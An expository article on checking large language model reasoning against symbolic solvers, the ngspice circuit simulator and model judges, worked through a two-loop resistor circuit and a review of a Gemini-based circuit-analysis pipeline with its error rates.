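# Verifying large language model reasoning with symbolic solvers and circuit simulators

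## What is checked, and the circuit used as an example

Large language models are programs trained on text to produce more text, and people now use them to solve problems in mathematics, physics and engineering. A model usually writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before its answer. Jason Wei and colleagues popularized the term in 2022. Both the steps and the answer can look right but be wrong, because a false derivation has the same symbols and layout as a sound one. Verification means testing the steps and the answer against something independent of the model.

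A verifier, the person or program that does the testing, may examine the answer, the steps, or the cause of a failure.

Checking an answer means comparing it with a reference answer, a value that somebody computed or wrote independently of the model. The comparison takes little compute and ignores the chain of thought. Developers also use such comparisons in training, where a program rewards the model whenever its answer matches the reference. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of the mistakes such programs make and their effects on training.

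Checking steps means testing whether each line of the chain of thought is true and follows from the lines before it. Usually the aim is to find the earliest wrong step. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain why with an example in *PROCESSBENCH*. If one step computes x = 2 when x should be 3, later steps may obey every rule of algebra but still use a wrong value, so careful readers would disagree about whether those steps are correct. The experts who annotated the paper's 3,400 solutions therefore marked only the first error in each. Errors included bad arithmetic, unwarranted assumptions, misapplied concepts and missing conditions.

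Error attribution goes further by identifying the cause of a failure. Suppose the correct current is −1 A and a model's solution gives +1 A. The model may have made an arithmetic slip, written an equation that misdescribes the circuit, or ignored the direction the problem defined as positive for current. These errors produce the same wrong number but need different remedies. In *CircuChain*, Ravishankara (2026) treats a solution with the wrong current direction as a failure even if its final number looks correct, arguing that engineering work has to follow the stated method as well as reach the right value.

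### Three kinds of checker

Symbolic solvers manipulate equations or logical formulas by exact rules. Some are computer algebra systems, such as SymPy, which can solve a circuit's equations with letters in place of numbers. An SMT solver, such as Z3, decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all be true together. A proof assistant, such as Lean, accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. With tools like these, a verifier can test whether a step follows from the lines above it, meaning that the step is true in every case where those lines are true. The guarantee covers the formula, not the English sentence it represents. As Gupta and Joshi point out, Lean certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement captures the intended problem.

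A circuit simulator numerically computes a circuit's voltages and currents from a netlist, a text file that lists the components, their values and the nodes they connect. The usual open-source simulator is ngspice. A simulator supplies a reference answer but has no access to the language model's steps. It also simulates the circuit exactly as the netlist describes it, even if the netlist contains a mistake. In *Validation and Simulation Catch Different Errors*, Hedayati Pirouzan (2026) left one end of a resistor unconnected in a simple 5 V divider. ngspice returned 5.00 V instead of the intended 2.50 V, with no error or warning.

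Solutions can also be checked by another model. A process reward model is trained to score each step of a solution for correctness, while an LLM judge is a general language model prompted to grade or classify another model's work. The judge prompt in *Beyond Correctness* (2025) lists guessing, skipped steps, arithmetic errors and misused theorems as flaws, and the judge has to identify the earliest flawed step even when the final answer is correct. Both kinds of checker can read ordinary prose that hasn't been translated into formulas or netlists. But their verdicts are also model outputs, so they are open to the same doubts as the solution.

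Any checker can err in two directions. In a false acceptance it passes a wrong step or answer; in a false rejection it fails a correct one. Gupta and Joshi define the two rates as conditional probabilities:

- false acceptance rate = P(the checker passes the work, given that the work is wrong)
- false rejection rate = P(the checker fails the work, given that the work is correct)

Evaluating a checker requires both its false acceptance rate and its false rejection rate, because a checker that passes everything never rejects good work. These rates also depend on what counts as wrong. Accepting a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a false acceptance only if the checker is meant to certify the reasoning.

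Programs that compare answers by fixed rules mostly err by rejecting correct answers. In the tests of *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), an answer that passed the rules was almost certainly correct, but on a difficult dataset the share of correct answers that passed fell to 78%. Notation causes many of these false rejections. In an example from *TinyV* (2025), an interval that ends in ∞ fails against a reference that ends in +∞. Language models tend to err by accepting wrong answers, though not always. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, where a rule-based checker had a false rejection rate of 10.4% and no false acceptances. A language model doing the same job had a false rejection rate of 16.2% and a false acceptance rate of 33.6%.

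### The circuit theory the example needs

Circuits suit this subject because a program can compute their answers exactly and the sign of each answer depends on a direction stated in the problem.

Voltage is a difference in electrical potential between two points, in volts (V). Current is the flow of charge, in amperes (A). Resistance, in ohms (Ω), relates the two through Ohm's law, v = iR. A node is a junction and everything joined to it by plain wire, all at the same potential. Engineers choose one node as ground, set its potential to 0 V and measure the other potentials relative to it. In *6.200 Lecture Notes*, Berggren (2023) writes Ohm's law in terms of potentials, giving the current from node A to node B through a resistance R as (eA − eB)/R, where eA and eB are the potentials of the two nodes and the order of subtraction determines the sign of the current.

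Kirchhoff's two laws govern how components combine. Under the current law, the total current into a node equals the total current out of it; otherwise charge would build up there, as Michigan State University's *Circuits and DC Instruments* explains. Under the voltage law, the rises and drops in potential around any closed loop sum to zero.

A sign convention is the declared direction or polarity in which a current or voltage counts as positive. Under the passive sign convention, positive current enters a component at the terminal labelled +, so a positive current through a resistor goes with a positive voltage drop. These are choices about labels. An instructor answering a student's question in MIT OpenCourseWare class notes calls the labelling "largely arbitrary" and warns against confusing it with the physical currents. (Simulators have a sign rule of their own for the current through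 a source.)

Mesh analysis assigns one circulating current to each window of the circuit diagram. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on the Node Method and the Loop Method* describe this current as a bookkeeping convenience, because the real current through a component is the signed sum of the mesh currents that pass through it. A mesh current leaves every node it enters, so the current law holds automatically and the equations come from the voltage law. Nodal analysis solves for the node potentials instead. The differences between them cancel around any loop, so the voltage law holds automatically and the equations come from the current law.

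### The two-loop circuit

The example circuit has a 10 V source and a 2 Ω resistor on the left, a 20 V source and a 2 Ω resistor on the right, and a 4 Ω resistor that both loops share. Both sources have their positive terminal at the top.

```
                  v
   +---[ 2 Ω ]----+----[ 2 Ω ]---+
   |              |              |
  (+)          [ 4 Ω ]          (+)
  10 V    i1 ↻    |    i2 ↻     20 V
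  (-)             |             (-)
   |              |              |
   +--------------+--------------+
            ground (0 V)
```

The problem declares both mesh currents, i1 and i2, clockwise, and asks for them and for the potential v of the middle node.

When all mesh currents run in the same rotational direction, the sign rules in University of Saskatchewan's *7.1 Mesh Analysis* apply. A source contributes +V if the mesh current passes through it from negative to positive, and −V if it passes from positive to negative. A resistor in only one mesh contributes −R times that mesh's current. A resistor shared by two meshes contributes −R times the difference between their currents (the mesh's own current minus its neighbour's).

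Clockwise around the left mesh, the path goes up through the 10 V source, right through the 2 Ω resistor and down through the shared 4 Ω resistor, where i2 runs the opposite way:

10 − 2 i1 − 4(i1 − i2) = 0, which rearranges to 6 i1 − 4 i2 = 10.

Around the right mesh, the path goes up through the 4 Ω resistor, right through the other 2 Ω resistor and down through the 20 V source, from positive to negative:

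−4(i2 − i1) − 2 i2 − 20 = 0, which rearranges to −4 i1 + 6 i2 = −20.

To eliminate i2, multiply the left-mesh equation by 3 and the right-mesh equation by 2:

18 i1 − 12 i2 = 30

−8 i1 + 12 i2 = −40

Adding them gives 10 i1 = −10, so i1 = −1 A. Putting that into the left-mesh equation gives −6 − 4 i2 = 10, so i2 = −4 A. The current down through the middle resistor is i1 − i2 = −1 + 4 = 3 A, and by Ohm's law v = 4 × 3 = 12 V. The outer branches give the same voltage, with v = 10 − 2 i1 = 12 V from the left and v = 20 + 2 i2 = 12 V from the right.

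The minus signs mean the real currents run anticlockwise. The stronger source drives 4 A into the middle node. 3 A of this goes down through the shared resistor, and 1 A flows backwards into the 10 V source, as a charger pushes current into a battery.

Textbooks often treat a negative current as a wrong guess about direction and correct it afterwards. All About Circuits works through a circuit of the same layout, with 28 V and 7 V sources, and draws the right-hand current anticlockwise. The tutorial gets −1 A for that current, then reverses the arrow and calls the current +1 A. This is harmless there because the arrow changes along with the number, but it produces an error if the problem fixes the arrow in advance. Here the correct answer is i1 = −1 A, not +1 A.

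Nodal analysis confirms the voltage with a single equation. Current reaches the middle node from both sources and leaves through the 4 Ω resistor:

(10 − v)/2 + (20 − v)/2 = v/4

Multiplying through by 4 gives 20 − 2v + 40 − 2v = v, so 5v = 60 and v = 12 V. The three terms are then −1 A, 4 A and 3 A, the same currents as before.

The agreement between mesh and nodal analysis is evidence that the algebra is right, because the two methods use different unknowns and equations, and a slip would rarely affect both in the same way. It doesn't show that the diagram was read correctly. Someone who read the 20 V source as upside down would get v = −4 V by both methods. *Enhancing Large Language Model-Based Systems for End-to-End Circuit Analysis Problem Solving* (2025) describes the same problem in a system that compares a model's answer with ngspice output. If both start from the same wrongly extracted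 circuit, they can reach the same wrong answer, and the comparison won't catch it.

### A right answer from wrong steps

Now take a solution whose chain of thought adopts clockwise currents, as the problem requires, and goes on to these two lines:

i1 = +1 A

v = 10 + 2 i1 = 12 V

Both lines contain a sign error. The current is −1 A, and the relation should be v = 10 − 2 i1, because a clockwise current flows from the source to the node and the potential drops across the resistor in that direction. Either mistake alone would give 8 V. Together they cancel, so a checker that compares 12 V with the reference accepts the solution.

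The two sign errors cancel for any choice of voltages and resistances, because flipping both the sign of i1 and the sign in front of 2 i1 leaves the product unchanged. Skelic, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *CIRCUIT*, posed each of their circuit questions with five different sets of component values, reasoning that a model that gets all five right very probably understands the circuit. This method is good at exposing numerical accidents, such as cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4, but a solution with the paired sign errors would pass all five versions.

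Asking for more of the working exposes the error. If the problem requires i1 as well as v, +1 A fails against the reference, because Ravishankara passes a solution only when every requested current and voltage is within tolerance. A step checker can also catch the error at the line i1 = +1 A, because with i2 = −4 A that value would put 5 A through the shared resistor and the node at 20 V.

The cause of the errors is harder to identify. The lines "i1 = +1 A" and "v = 12 V" would both be correct in a solution that had defined i1 as anticlockwise, and its only fault would be that it did not use the direction the problem set. The two lines alone do not distinguish that case from two separate errors. Any evidence would be in the earlier lines, where the solution defines its currents and writes its loop equations.

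Other kinds of error can also leave the answer correct. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, sorted those they found in a small model's mathematics into six types. In one example, a solution finds x = −5 when x is 5, but the final answer is still correct because the question asks for |x|. In others, a solution divides by x without ruling out zero, or generalises from a few cases to a rule that happens to hold. The "miracle steps" of the title are jumps to the correct expression without a derivation.

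How often this happens depends heavily on how hard the problems are. Among solutions with correct final answers, Zheng and colleagues found at least one wrong step in 3.5% for grade-school problems, 18.8% and 32.2% for two harder sets, and 51.8% for the hardest set, at olympiad level. These figures are stronger because human experts judged the steps, although about 30% of the solutions were dropped during annotation, mostly because the experts could not agree. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) put the share at 20% to 40% for three open models. Their range deserves less weight because they used a language model as judge, and they found that many such judges flag trivial flaws like an unsimplified fraction.

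For circuits, Skelic and colleagues reviewed answers from GPT-4o by hand and found that the automatic grader had wrongly accepted an answer in about 5% of gradings. Fewer than half of the model's answers passed, so if the 5% is a share of all gradings, roughly one accepted answer in ten was unsound.

These figures come from models of 2024 and 2025, and stronger models seem to reduce the problem without eliminating it. Mang and colleagues picked 32 problems that their small model had answered correctly only through bad reasoning, and gave them to leading systems of the time. The reasoning was flawed in 12 of 25 correct answers from OpenAI's o4-mini and 4 of 29 from GPT-5. Because of how the problems were selected, those rates are useless as general estimates, but the difference between the two models is informative.

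This may be partly because the model's answer does not always come from its written steps. When Mang and colleagues made their small model answer without writing any steps, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely candidates for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. The figure was 83% for problems where its full solutions had contained a miracle step, compared with 63% for problems where they had reached the correct answer through other kinds of flawed reasoning. They suspect that the model had memorised answers during training, but the link is a correlation, and they do not rule out that some of the problems were easy to guess.

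## Computing a reference answer you can trust

The answers for the two-loop circuit (12 V, −1 A and −4 A) came from hand algebra, but a benchmark with a hundred problems needs a program to compute its answers. In the simplest arrangement, whoever sets the problem also writes the netlist. The tested model gets the problem in words and returns numbers without using the simulator, so its mistakes cannot affect the reference answer. Ravishankara uses this arrangement. A program fills a fixed template for each circuit layout with the problem's values and source orientations, and ngspice solves the circuit.

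The two-loop circuit takes five component lines:

```
Two-loop circuit
V1 1 0 10
R1 1 2 2
R3 2 0 4
R2 2 3 2
V2 3 0 20
.op
.end
```

Each component line gives a name, two nodes and a value. Node 0 is ground, node 2 is the middle node, and nodes 1 and 3 are the tops of the two sources. For a voltage source, the first node is the positive terminal. The `.op` line makes the simulator compute the DC operating point, which consists of the steady voltages and currents.

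Vogt, Atkinson and colleagues (2026) explain in *Ngspice User's Manual* that ngspice always treats the first line of the file as a title. If the examiner forgets the title line, ngspice reads the line for V1 as the title and the 10 V source disappears. The remaining circuit is still solvable, with v = 20 × 4/6 = 13.33 V.

### How the simulator sets up its equations

ngspice belongs to the SPICE family of simulators, which use a version of nodal analysis. Ordinary nodal analysis writes every current in terms of node potentials, using Ohm's law. That fails for an ideal voltage source, which holds its voltage at any current, so the potentials at its ends don't determine the current through it. Modified nodal analysis makes each source current an extra unknown and adds the source's voltage as an extra equation.

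Let e1, e2 and e3 be the potentials of the three nodes, and let i(V1) and i(V2) be the currents through the sources, counted from the plus terminal through the source to the minus terminal. The currents leaving each node sum to zero:

```
node 1:    (e1 − e2)/2 + i(V1) = 0
node 2:    (e2 − e1)/2 + e2/4 + (e2 − e3)/2 = 0
node 3:    (e3 − e2)/2 + i(V2) = 0
source 1:  e1 = 10
source 2:  e3 = 20
```

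The simulator stores these as a matrix:

```
   e1     e2     e3    i(V1)  i(V2)
[  0.5   −0.5    0      1      0  ]     0
[ −0.5    1.25  −0.5    0      0  ]     0
[  0     −0.5    0.5    0      1  ]  =  0
[  1      0      0      0      0  ]    10
[  0      0      1      0      0  ]    20
```

A program can build the matrix one netlist line at a time. A resistor R between nodes a and b adds 1/R to the diagonal entries for a and b and subtracts 1/R from entries (a, b) and (b, a). A resistor to ground adds 1/R only to the diagonal entry for its other node, so the middle node's diagonal entry is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/2 = 1.25. A voltage source adds a row and a column, each with a 1 for its plus terminal and a −1 for its minus terminal unless that terminal is at ground.

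With e1 = 10 and e3 = 20, the equation for node 2 becomes 1.25 e2 = 15, so e2 = 12 V. Node 1 then gives i(V1) = +1 A, and node 3 gives i(V2) = −4 A.

### Converting the simulator's signs

The mesh currents were i1 = −1 A and i2 = −4 A, so the simulator's first current has the opposite sign. Both results are correct because they use different reference directions for the current through the left source. Vogt and colleagues define positive source current as flowing "from the positive node, through the source, to the negative node". The clockwise current i1 goes up through the left source, from minus to plus, which is against that direction, while i2, also clockwise, goes down through the right source, from plus to minus, which matches it.

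| ngspice output | Conversion | Mesh current |
|---|---|---|
| i(V1) = +1 A | i1 = −i(V1) | −1 A |
| i(V2) = −4 A | i2 = i(V2) | −4 A |

A grader that reads i(V1) as i1 stores +1 A as the reference. It then fails every model that correctly answers −1 A and passes a model that answers +1 A. The failures would also be misleading, because the correct answers would appear to have the right magnitude but the wrong sign, as answers do when a model ignores the declared direction. Reversing the sign of every source current would not fix this, because i2 would become +4 A.

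The pattern is easy to misremember because the sources in most published examples deliver power, and SPICE prints a negative current for a source that delivers power. CircuitBread's *Example Circuits and Netlists* includes a circuit with the same layout, 24 V and 15 V sources, and resistors of several kilohms. SPICE prints source currents of −1.425 mA and −0.6485 mA for it, while the clockwise mesh currents would be +1.425 mA and −0.6485 mA. In the two-loop circuit, the 10 V source absorbs power, so its printed current is positive.

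The relation v = 10 − 2 i1 gives a quick test of the conversion, because +1 A would put the middle node at 8 V instead of 12 V. The examiner can also avoid the conversion by measuring the current directly. A source of zero volts acts as an ammeter in ngspice, because it carries current without changing the circuit. Replacing the line for R1 with these two lines puts one in the left loop, with its plus terminal on the side where the clockwise current enters:

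```
VM1 1 4 0
R1 4 2 2
```

Now i(VM1) is i1, sign included.

### Solving the same circuit twice

A second program that solves the circuit by another route can catch mistakes in the netlist. For a circuit this small, SymPy can solve the two mesh equations symbolically. With R3 as the shared resistor,

D = R1 R2 + R1 R3 + R2 R3

i1 = (V1 (R2 + R3) − V2 R3) / D

i2 = (V1 R3 − V2 (R1 + R3)) / D

The values in the example give D = 20, i1 = (60 − 80)/20 = −1 A and i2 = (40 − 120)/20 = −4 A.

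This would catch the missing title, because 12 V and 13.33 V disagree. It would also catch a unit error. ngspice reads the suffix M as milli and Meg as mega, so an examiner who wants a shared resistor of 4 megohms and types `4M` gets 4 milliohms. The simulator returns about 0.06 V at the middle node, while the formula gives 15 V for 4,000,000 Ω.

Checking ngspice against a mesh solver exposes a forgotten sign conversion, because the mesh solver returns i1 itself, −1 A, while ngspice returns +1 A. Another nodal program might not expose the error. Analog Insydes, a symbolic circuit package, counts source current from plus to minus as ngspice does, according to Wolfram's *VoltageSource* documentation. Both programs would return +1 A, and the grader could still mistake that value for i1.

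Ravishankara requires ngspice to agree with a separately written Python solver on every recorded voltage and current. *CircuitSense* (Akbari, Gao and colleagues, 2025) combined SPICE simulation with Lcapy, a symbolic program, for thousands of randomly generated circuits. Like SPICE, Lcapy uses modified nodal analysis, so it is a less independent check than a mesh solver. The pipeline also skipped the symbolic analysis when it would have taken too long.

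Two programs that inherit the same mistake can agree on a wrong answer, just as mesh and nodal analysis agree when both start from a misread diagram. Templates make this worse, since one wrong template spoils every problem built from it. *OpenProblemBench* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved research questions, similarly warns that its own evaluators may share errors, so their agreement alone gives no estimate of how often they are wrong. A better safeguard is to have a second person build the circuit from the wording of the problem, without seeing the template.

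Solving a problem twice can also fail to reveal that the question is ambiguous. If the problem asks for "the mesh currents" without giving a direction, −1 A and +1 A are both defensible answers for i1, but two programs that both assume clockwise currents will agree. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a benchmark of research-level physics. The question asked for the energy of a magnetic model with a coupling strength of 1, but did not specify whether the coupling multiplied Pauli matrices or spin operators, which are half as large. The energy involves products of two of these, so the two readings give answers that differ by a factor of four.

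Such gaps are hard to see in advance. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems from specialists, and discovered only after the final runs that two of them left a convention open. They changed the grading key to accept the conventions the models had used. That is fair to those models, but another model could use a different legitimate convention and fail, so stating the convention in the problem is a better fix.

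### How close an answer must be

A model that writes 11.99 V has probably rounded, so a grader needs a tolerance. Ravishankara combines two:

|answer − true value| ≤ max(absolute tolerance, relative tolerance × |true value|)

Suppose the absolute tolerance for currents is 0.001 A and the relative tolerance is 1%. Two variations on the example show that both are needed.

- **A value near zero.** If the right-hand source is 15 V instead of 20 V, i1 = (60 − 60)/20 = 0 A and the middle node is at 10 V. A solver who rounds that potential to 9.999 V gets i1 = 0.0005 A. One per cent of zero is zero, so a relative tolerance alone would reject this and every other answer except exactly 0. The combined rule allows an error of 0.001 A and accepts it.
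- **A large value.** If the original resistances are in milliohms instead of ohms, i2 = −4,000 A. An absolute tolerance alone would reject −3,999 A. The combined rule allows an error of 40 A and accepts it.

The absolute tolerance can also accept answers with the wrong sign. If the true current is 0.0004 A and the model answers −0.0004 A, the error is 0.0008 A and the answer passes. Any value smaller than half the absolute tolerance passes with either sign, so a test of sign conventions needs component values that keep the currents well above the tolerance. The tolerance also has to suit the scale of the circuit. In the CircuitBread example, a tolerance of 0.001 A would accept 0 A for the current through the 15 V source.

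Some problems ask for a formula instead of a number, and the same formula can be written in many ways. Chandra and colleagues considered having a language model convert answers to standard notation before comparing them, but rejected this because it would add another source of error. Instead, they added numerical values to the problems and graded the resulting numbers. Akbari and colleagues kept the formulas and used a program that subtracts the reference from the model's expression and simplifies the difference with SymPy. If simplification takes too long, the program evaluates both expressions at 100 random complex frequencies. This is a strong test for circuits of ordinary size, because two different ratios of polynomials can agree at only a limited number of frequencies.

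### Convergence, starting values and time steps

The two-loop circuit is linear, meaning that its equations only add currents and voltages multiplied by constants, so the simulator can find the answer by solving one matrix equation. Diodes and transistors have a curved relation between voltage and current, so for circuits that contain them ngspice uses the Newton–Raphson method. It guesses the voltages, replaces each curve with its tangent at the guess, solves the resulting linear circuit, and repeats from the new voltages. By default it stops when successive voltages differ by no more than about 0.1% or a microvolt, with a similar condition on currents. The size of the last step is usually close to the remaining error, but this is not guaranteed. A grading tolerance tighter than 0.1% would therefore make little sense for such circuits unless the examiner also tightened the simulator's settings.

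If the guesses never settle, ngspice tries other methods, such as setting all the sources to zero and gradually raising them to full strength. If these also fail, it ends the run. Vogt and colleagues attribute most DC failures to mistakes in the connections or component values, so an examiner should treat a failure as a sign that the problem may be faulty, and not just drop the missing value from the results.

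A run can also converge on one of several valid answers. A latch, a circuit that stores one bit, has two stable states, and the simulator's starting guess may determine which one it reports. The examiner can steer the simulator toward one state with a `.nodeset` line, but the problem has to specify the intended state.

Circuits that change over time add the question of where they start. Put a capacitor of 1 millifarad across the shared resistor of the two-loop circuit. The three resistors in parallel act on it as a resistance of 0.8 Ω, so the time constant is τ = 0.8 Ω × 1 mF = 0.8 ms. If the capacitor starts uncharged,

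v(t) = 12 (1 − e^(−t/τ)),

which gives 7.59 V after 0.8 ms. An ordinary `.tran` run, ngspice's simulation over time, gives 12 V at that moment and every other. Before it starts the clock, the program finds the steady state, in which the capacitor is already full. Adding the keyword `uic` (use initial conditions) skips that step, and the capacitor then starts at zero unless the netlist gives another value. Both runs finish normally, but only one answers a question about an uncharged capacitor.

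The curve is an approximation because the simulator advances in finite time steps. SIMetrix's *Accuracy and Integration Methods*, from the manual of a commercial simulator, explains that smaller steps improve accuracy but lengthen the run. ngspice's default method is the trapezoidal rule, which uses the average of the slopes at the start and end of each step. Applying the rule by hand to the charging capacitor gives 8.00 V with one step of 0.8 ms, an error of over 5%. Ten steps of 0.08 ms give 7.589 V, against an exact 7.585 V. ngspice adjusts its step size and by default takes at least 50 steps over the recorded part of a run, so it would avoid the 5% error here, but it can still be inaccurate for a brief event in a long simulation. The usual check is to halve the largest allowed step and see whether the answer changes by more than a small part of the grading tolerance.

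### When the reference is wrong

Many problems have no simulator, so the reference answer has to come from a person's solution. Chandra and colleagues relied on the specialists who contributed the problems. The best system they tested, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with web search and programming tools, solved 49 of the 50 problems. The first marking had counted several more of its answers as wrong. Rechecking those answers with the specialists revealed subtle errors in the original solutions, and each corrected solution agreed with the model. Each uncorrected error would have lowered the model's score by two percentage points.

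Ansari and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale when physicists audited six published benchmarks. On four of them, the auditors reviewed every question for which the grader had rejected all attempts by another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, a total of 250 questions. In 143, the question or its reference solution was defective. In 95, the model was right and the grader had failed to recognise it, in one case because the model wrote P/(3√6) and the reference had the equivalent √6 P/18. The model was wrong in 12. These proportions do not describe the benchmarks as a whole, because the auditors reviewed only questions that a very strong model had apparently failed. They do suggest that when such a model contradicts a reference, the reference should be checked before the model's mistake is classified.

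Reviewing only the failures biases scores upward, because it can change a fail to a pass but never a pass to a fail. If the model made the same mistake as the reference, the wrong reference stays in place. This is plausible in TheoPhysEval, where some of the specialists had used AI tools to help solve their own problems. To estimate how many such errors remain, someone could rework a random sample of the passed problems without seeing the reference solution or the model's.

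## When the model writes the simulator's input

In the arrangements described so far, a person or a fixed template wrote the netlist. Some textbook problems consist of only two sentences and a diagram, with no netlist or answer. For these, a language model that accepts images can write the netlist from the diagram as well as solve the problem. ngspice computes as accurately as before, but it simulates the model's version of the circuit, so its output isn't independent of the model and can't serve as a reference answer. The check instead compares ngspice's output with the model's own solution.

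Chen, Sun and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology tested a system of this kind in *Enhancing Large Language Model-Based Systems for End-to-End Circuit Analysis Problem Solving*. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 83 problems from an undergraduate course, covering topics from resistor networks to amplifiers and frequency response. They clarified four problems beforehand, for instance by stating which branch a labelled current flows through, because Gemini had trouble reading those details from the diagrams.

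### From the diagram to the comparison

The system works in eight steps:

1. Gemini describes the diagram in text, listing the components, their values, the nodes they join and the direction of every labelled current.
2. Two image-processing programs find the voltage and current sources and crop each one out of the picture. For ordinary sources the program is a neural network that the team trained on about 3,000 circuit images. For dependent sources, whose output follows a voltage or current elsewhere in the circuit, it is a script that looks for their diamond-shaped symbol.
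3. Gemini reads the polarity of each source from its cropped image. If this differs from the description in step 1, the cropped reading replaces it.
4. Gemini solves the problem, using its wording and the corrected description.
5. Gemini writes a netlist from the same description, then reviews it twice, once for syntax and once for accuracy.
6. ngspice runs the netlist.
7. Gemini writes a short Python program that evaluates its solution at the simulator's time points, and a separate program compares the two sets of numbers.
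8. If the numbers match, the system accepts the solution. If they don't, Gemini makes a fresh attempt at the solution or the netlist. If that fails too, a person corrects the circuit description and, as a last resort, comments on the faulty solution so that Gemini can try again.

The cropping in steps 2 and 3 addresses Gemini's errors in reading the polarity of sources. Working alone, Gemini misread the polarity of a source in 6 of the 17 problems it got wrong, but it read polarity reliably when the image contained only a single source.

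The netlist instructions cover several of the traps in the previous section. They repeat ngspice's sign rule for source currents, require a zero-volt source to measure any other current, and forbid `uic` unless the problem gives initial conditions. They also require Gemini to simulate the original circuit even if the problem prescribes a method such as superposition. The simulation then uses a different method from the written solution, so an algebra mistake in the solution is unlikely to recur in ngspice. But comparing the two results can't show whether the solution used the prescribed method.

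### Checking a design question by substitution

Five of the 83 problems ask for a component value that produces a given behaviour. ngspice can't solve for an unknown component directly, so Chen and colleagues substitute the model's answer into the circuit. For example, one problem gives three node voltages and asks for the gain of a dependent source. The netlist contains Gemini's answer for the gain as a known value, and the answer passes if ngspice returns the three voltages given in the problem.

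The two-loop circuit can illustrate this. Suppose a problem gives v = 12 V and asks for the shared resistance R. Nodal analysis gives

v = (10/2 + 20/2) / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/R) = 15 / (1 + 1/R)

An answer of 4 Ω gives 12 V and passes. An answer of 6 Ω gives 12.86 V and fails.

This is a better check than comparing two outputs of the same model, because the target voltage comes from the problem. But it still depends on Gemini reading the diagram correctly. If Gemini misread the 10 V source as 12 V, the numerator would become 16, and the solution would give R = 3 Ω. A netlist with the same misreading would then return exactly 12 V.

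Substitution also doesn't reveal missing solutions. The shared resistor in the example dissipates 36 W at 4 Ω, but it would also dissipate 36 W at 0.25 Ω. A solver asked for every resistance that dissipates 36 W could give only one of them and pass.

Seventeen of the 83 problems were unsuitable for simulation:

- Nine had no circuit diagram.
- Four asked for a formula and gave no component values.
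- Two had elements of unspecified type.
- One only required rewriting component values as phasors, the complex numbers that represent sinusoidal quantities.
- One asked for the resistance that draws the most power.

Gemini answered all 17 correctly within the pipeline, but ngspice would not have caught a mistake in any of them.

Some of these problems could be made checkable. In the two-loop circuit, the shared resistor dissipates the most power, 56.25 W, at 1 Ω. A single simulation gives that figure but doesn't show that it is a maximum. Two more runs, at 0.9 Ω and 1.1 Ω, give 56.09 W and 56.12 W, which is good evidence of a peak between them. For the formula problems, an examiner could substitute numbers for the letters and compare the results.

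### How much each stage added

| Stage | Correct answers out of 83 |
|---|---|
| Gemini with a single prompt | 66 (79.5%) |
| Better diagram reading and more detailed prompts | 71 (85.5%) |
| Automatic retries after a mismatch | 76 (91.6%) |
| Human help | 81 (97.6%) |

The paper's reported accuracy of 97.59% includes answers corrected with human help. After the automatic retries, seven answers were still wrong. People fixed one by correcting the circuit description and four by commenting on the solutions. Of the remaining two, one required solving three mesh equations with complex coefficients, and the other came from a misreading of the diagram that the comparison did not detect.

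The diagram-reading stage worked as intended for source polarity, which caused no errors in the pipeline's first pass. But the number of problems with mistakes about current direction rose from five when Gemini worked alone to nine in the first pass, despite a special prompt to trace each current.

The gain of five problems at each stage is also small compared with the apparent variation between runs. For the 66 problems suited to simulation, the errors listed for the original single-prompt test imply 51 correct answers, but a later table gives 46 for the same setup. The significance tests don't settle how much the simulator contributed, because they compare a single prompt with the whole pipeline, including human help. A more direct test would compare the simulator-driven retries with taking the most common answer from several Gemini attempts at each problem.

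Chen and colleagues also tried the 66 simulated problems with hand-drawn diagrams, and 43 new problems from a second textbook. In the table below, a description counts as correct only if a reviewer found no inconsistency with the diagram. The last column again includes human help.

| Diagrams | Correct descriptions | Single prompt | Full pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| First textbook, printed | 64/66 | 46/66 | 64/66 |
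| Hand-drawn on white paper | 56/66 | 47/66 | 60/66 |
| Hand-drawn on lined paper | 53/66 | 41/66 | 59/66 |
| Hand-drawn in a digital notebook | 58/66 | 40/66 | 60/66 |
| Hand-drawn with international (IEC) symbols | 57/66 | 45/66 | 61/66 |
| Second textbook, printed | 31/43 | 25/43 | 36/43 |

The pipeline helped in every case. Its lowest result was 84%, on the second textbook, where Gemini also described the smallest share of diagrams correctly. That book draws current arrows within the wires and unknown elements as irregular filled shapes.

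Across the first textbook's printed and hand-drawn diagrams, the pipeline took about five and a half minutes and cost 46 US cents per problem, while a single prompt took a minute and a half and cost 12 cents. The team estimated, from their own experience rather than a controlled study, that an expert needs two minutes to proofread a description, three minutes to comment on a solution, and ten minutes to solve an average problem by hand.

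### What the comparison caught

The final accuracy combines the simulator's contribution with everything else. To judge the comparison as a checker, it is better to look at the first pass, before any retries or human help. The problem-by-problem results for the 66 simulated problems give this table:

| | Results disagreed (flagged) | Results agreed (accepted) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answer was wrong | 11 | 1 | 12 |
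| Gemini's answer was right | 2 | 52 | 54 |
| Total | 13 | 53 | 66 |

The false acceptance rate was 1/12, or 8%, and the false rejection rate was 2/54, or 4%. In both false rejections, Gemini had solved the problem correctly but written a faulty netlist.

Twelve wrong answers are too few to estimate the false acceptance rate precisely. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from 0.2% to about 38%. If the true miss rate were 38%, a sample of 12 wrong answers would still contain at most one miss about 2.5% of the time.

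The comparison also caught most cases where both results were wrong. ngspice gave a wrong result for seven of the 66 problems, and Gemini's own solution was also wrong for five of those. The two wrong results agreed for one problem but differed for the other four, so the system still flagged those four. A mismatch is therefore a reason to check again, but it doesn't mean that ngspice is right.

Results from the second textbook suggest that the miss rate can be much higher. Gemini's first answers were wrong for 16 of the book's 43 problems, but only 11 problems went on to a second attempt. So at least five of the 16 wrong answers passed the comparison, a miss rate of at least 31%. Of the 32 answers accepted at first, at most 27 (84%) were right, compared with 52 of 53 for the first textbook.

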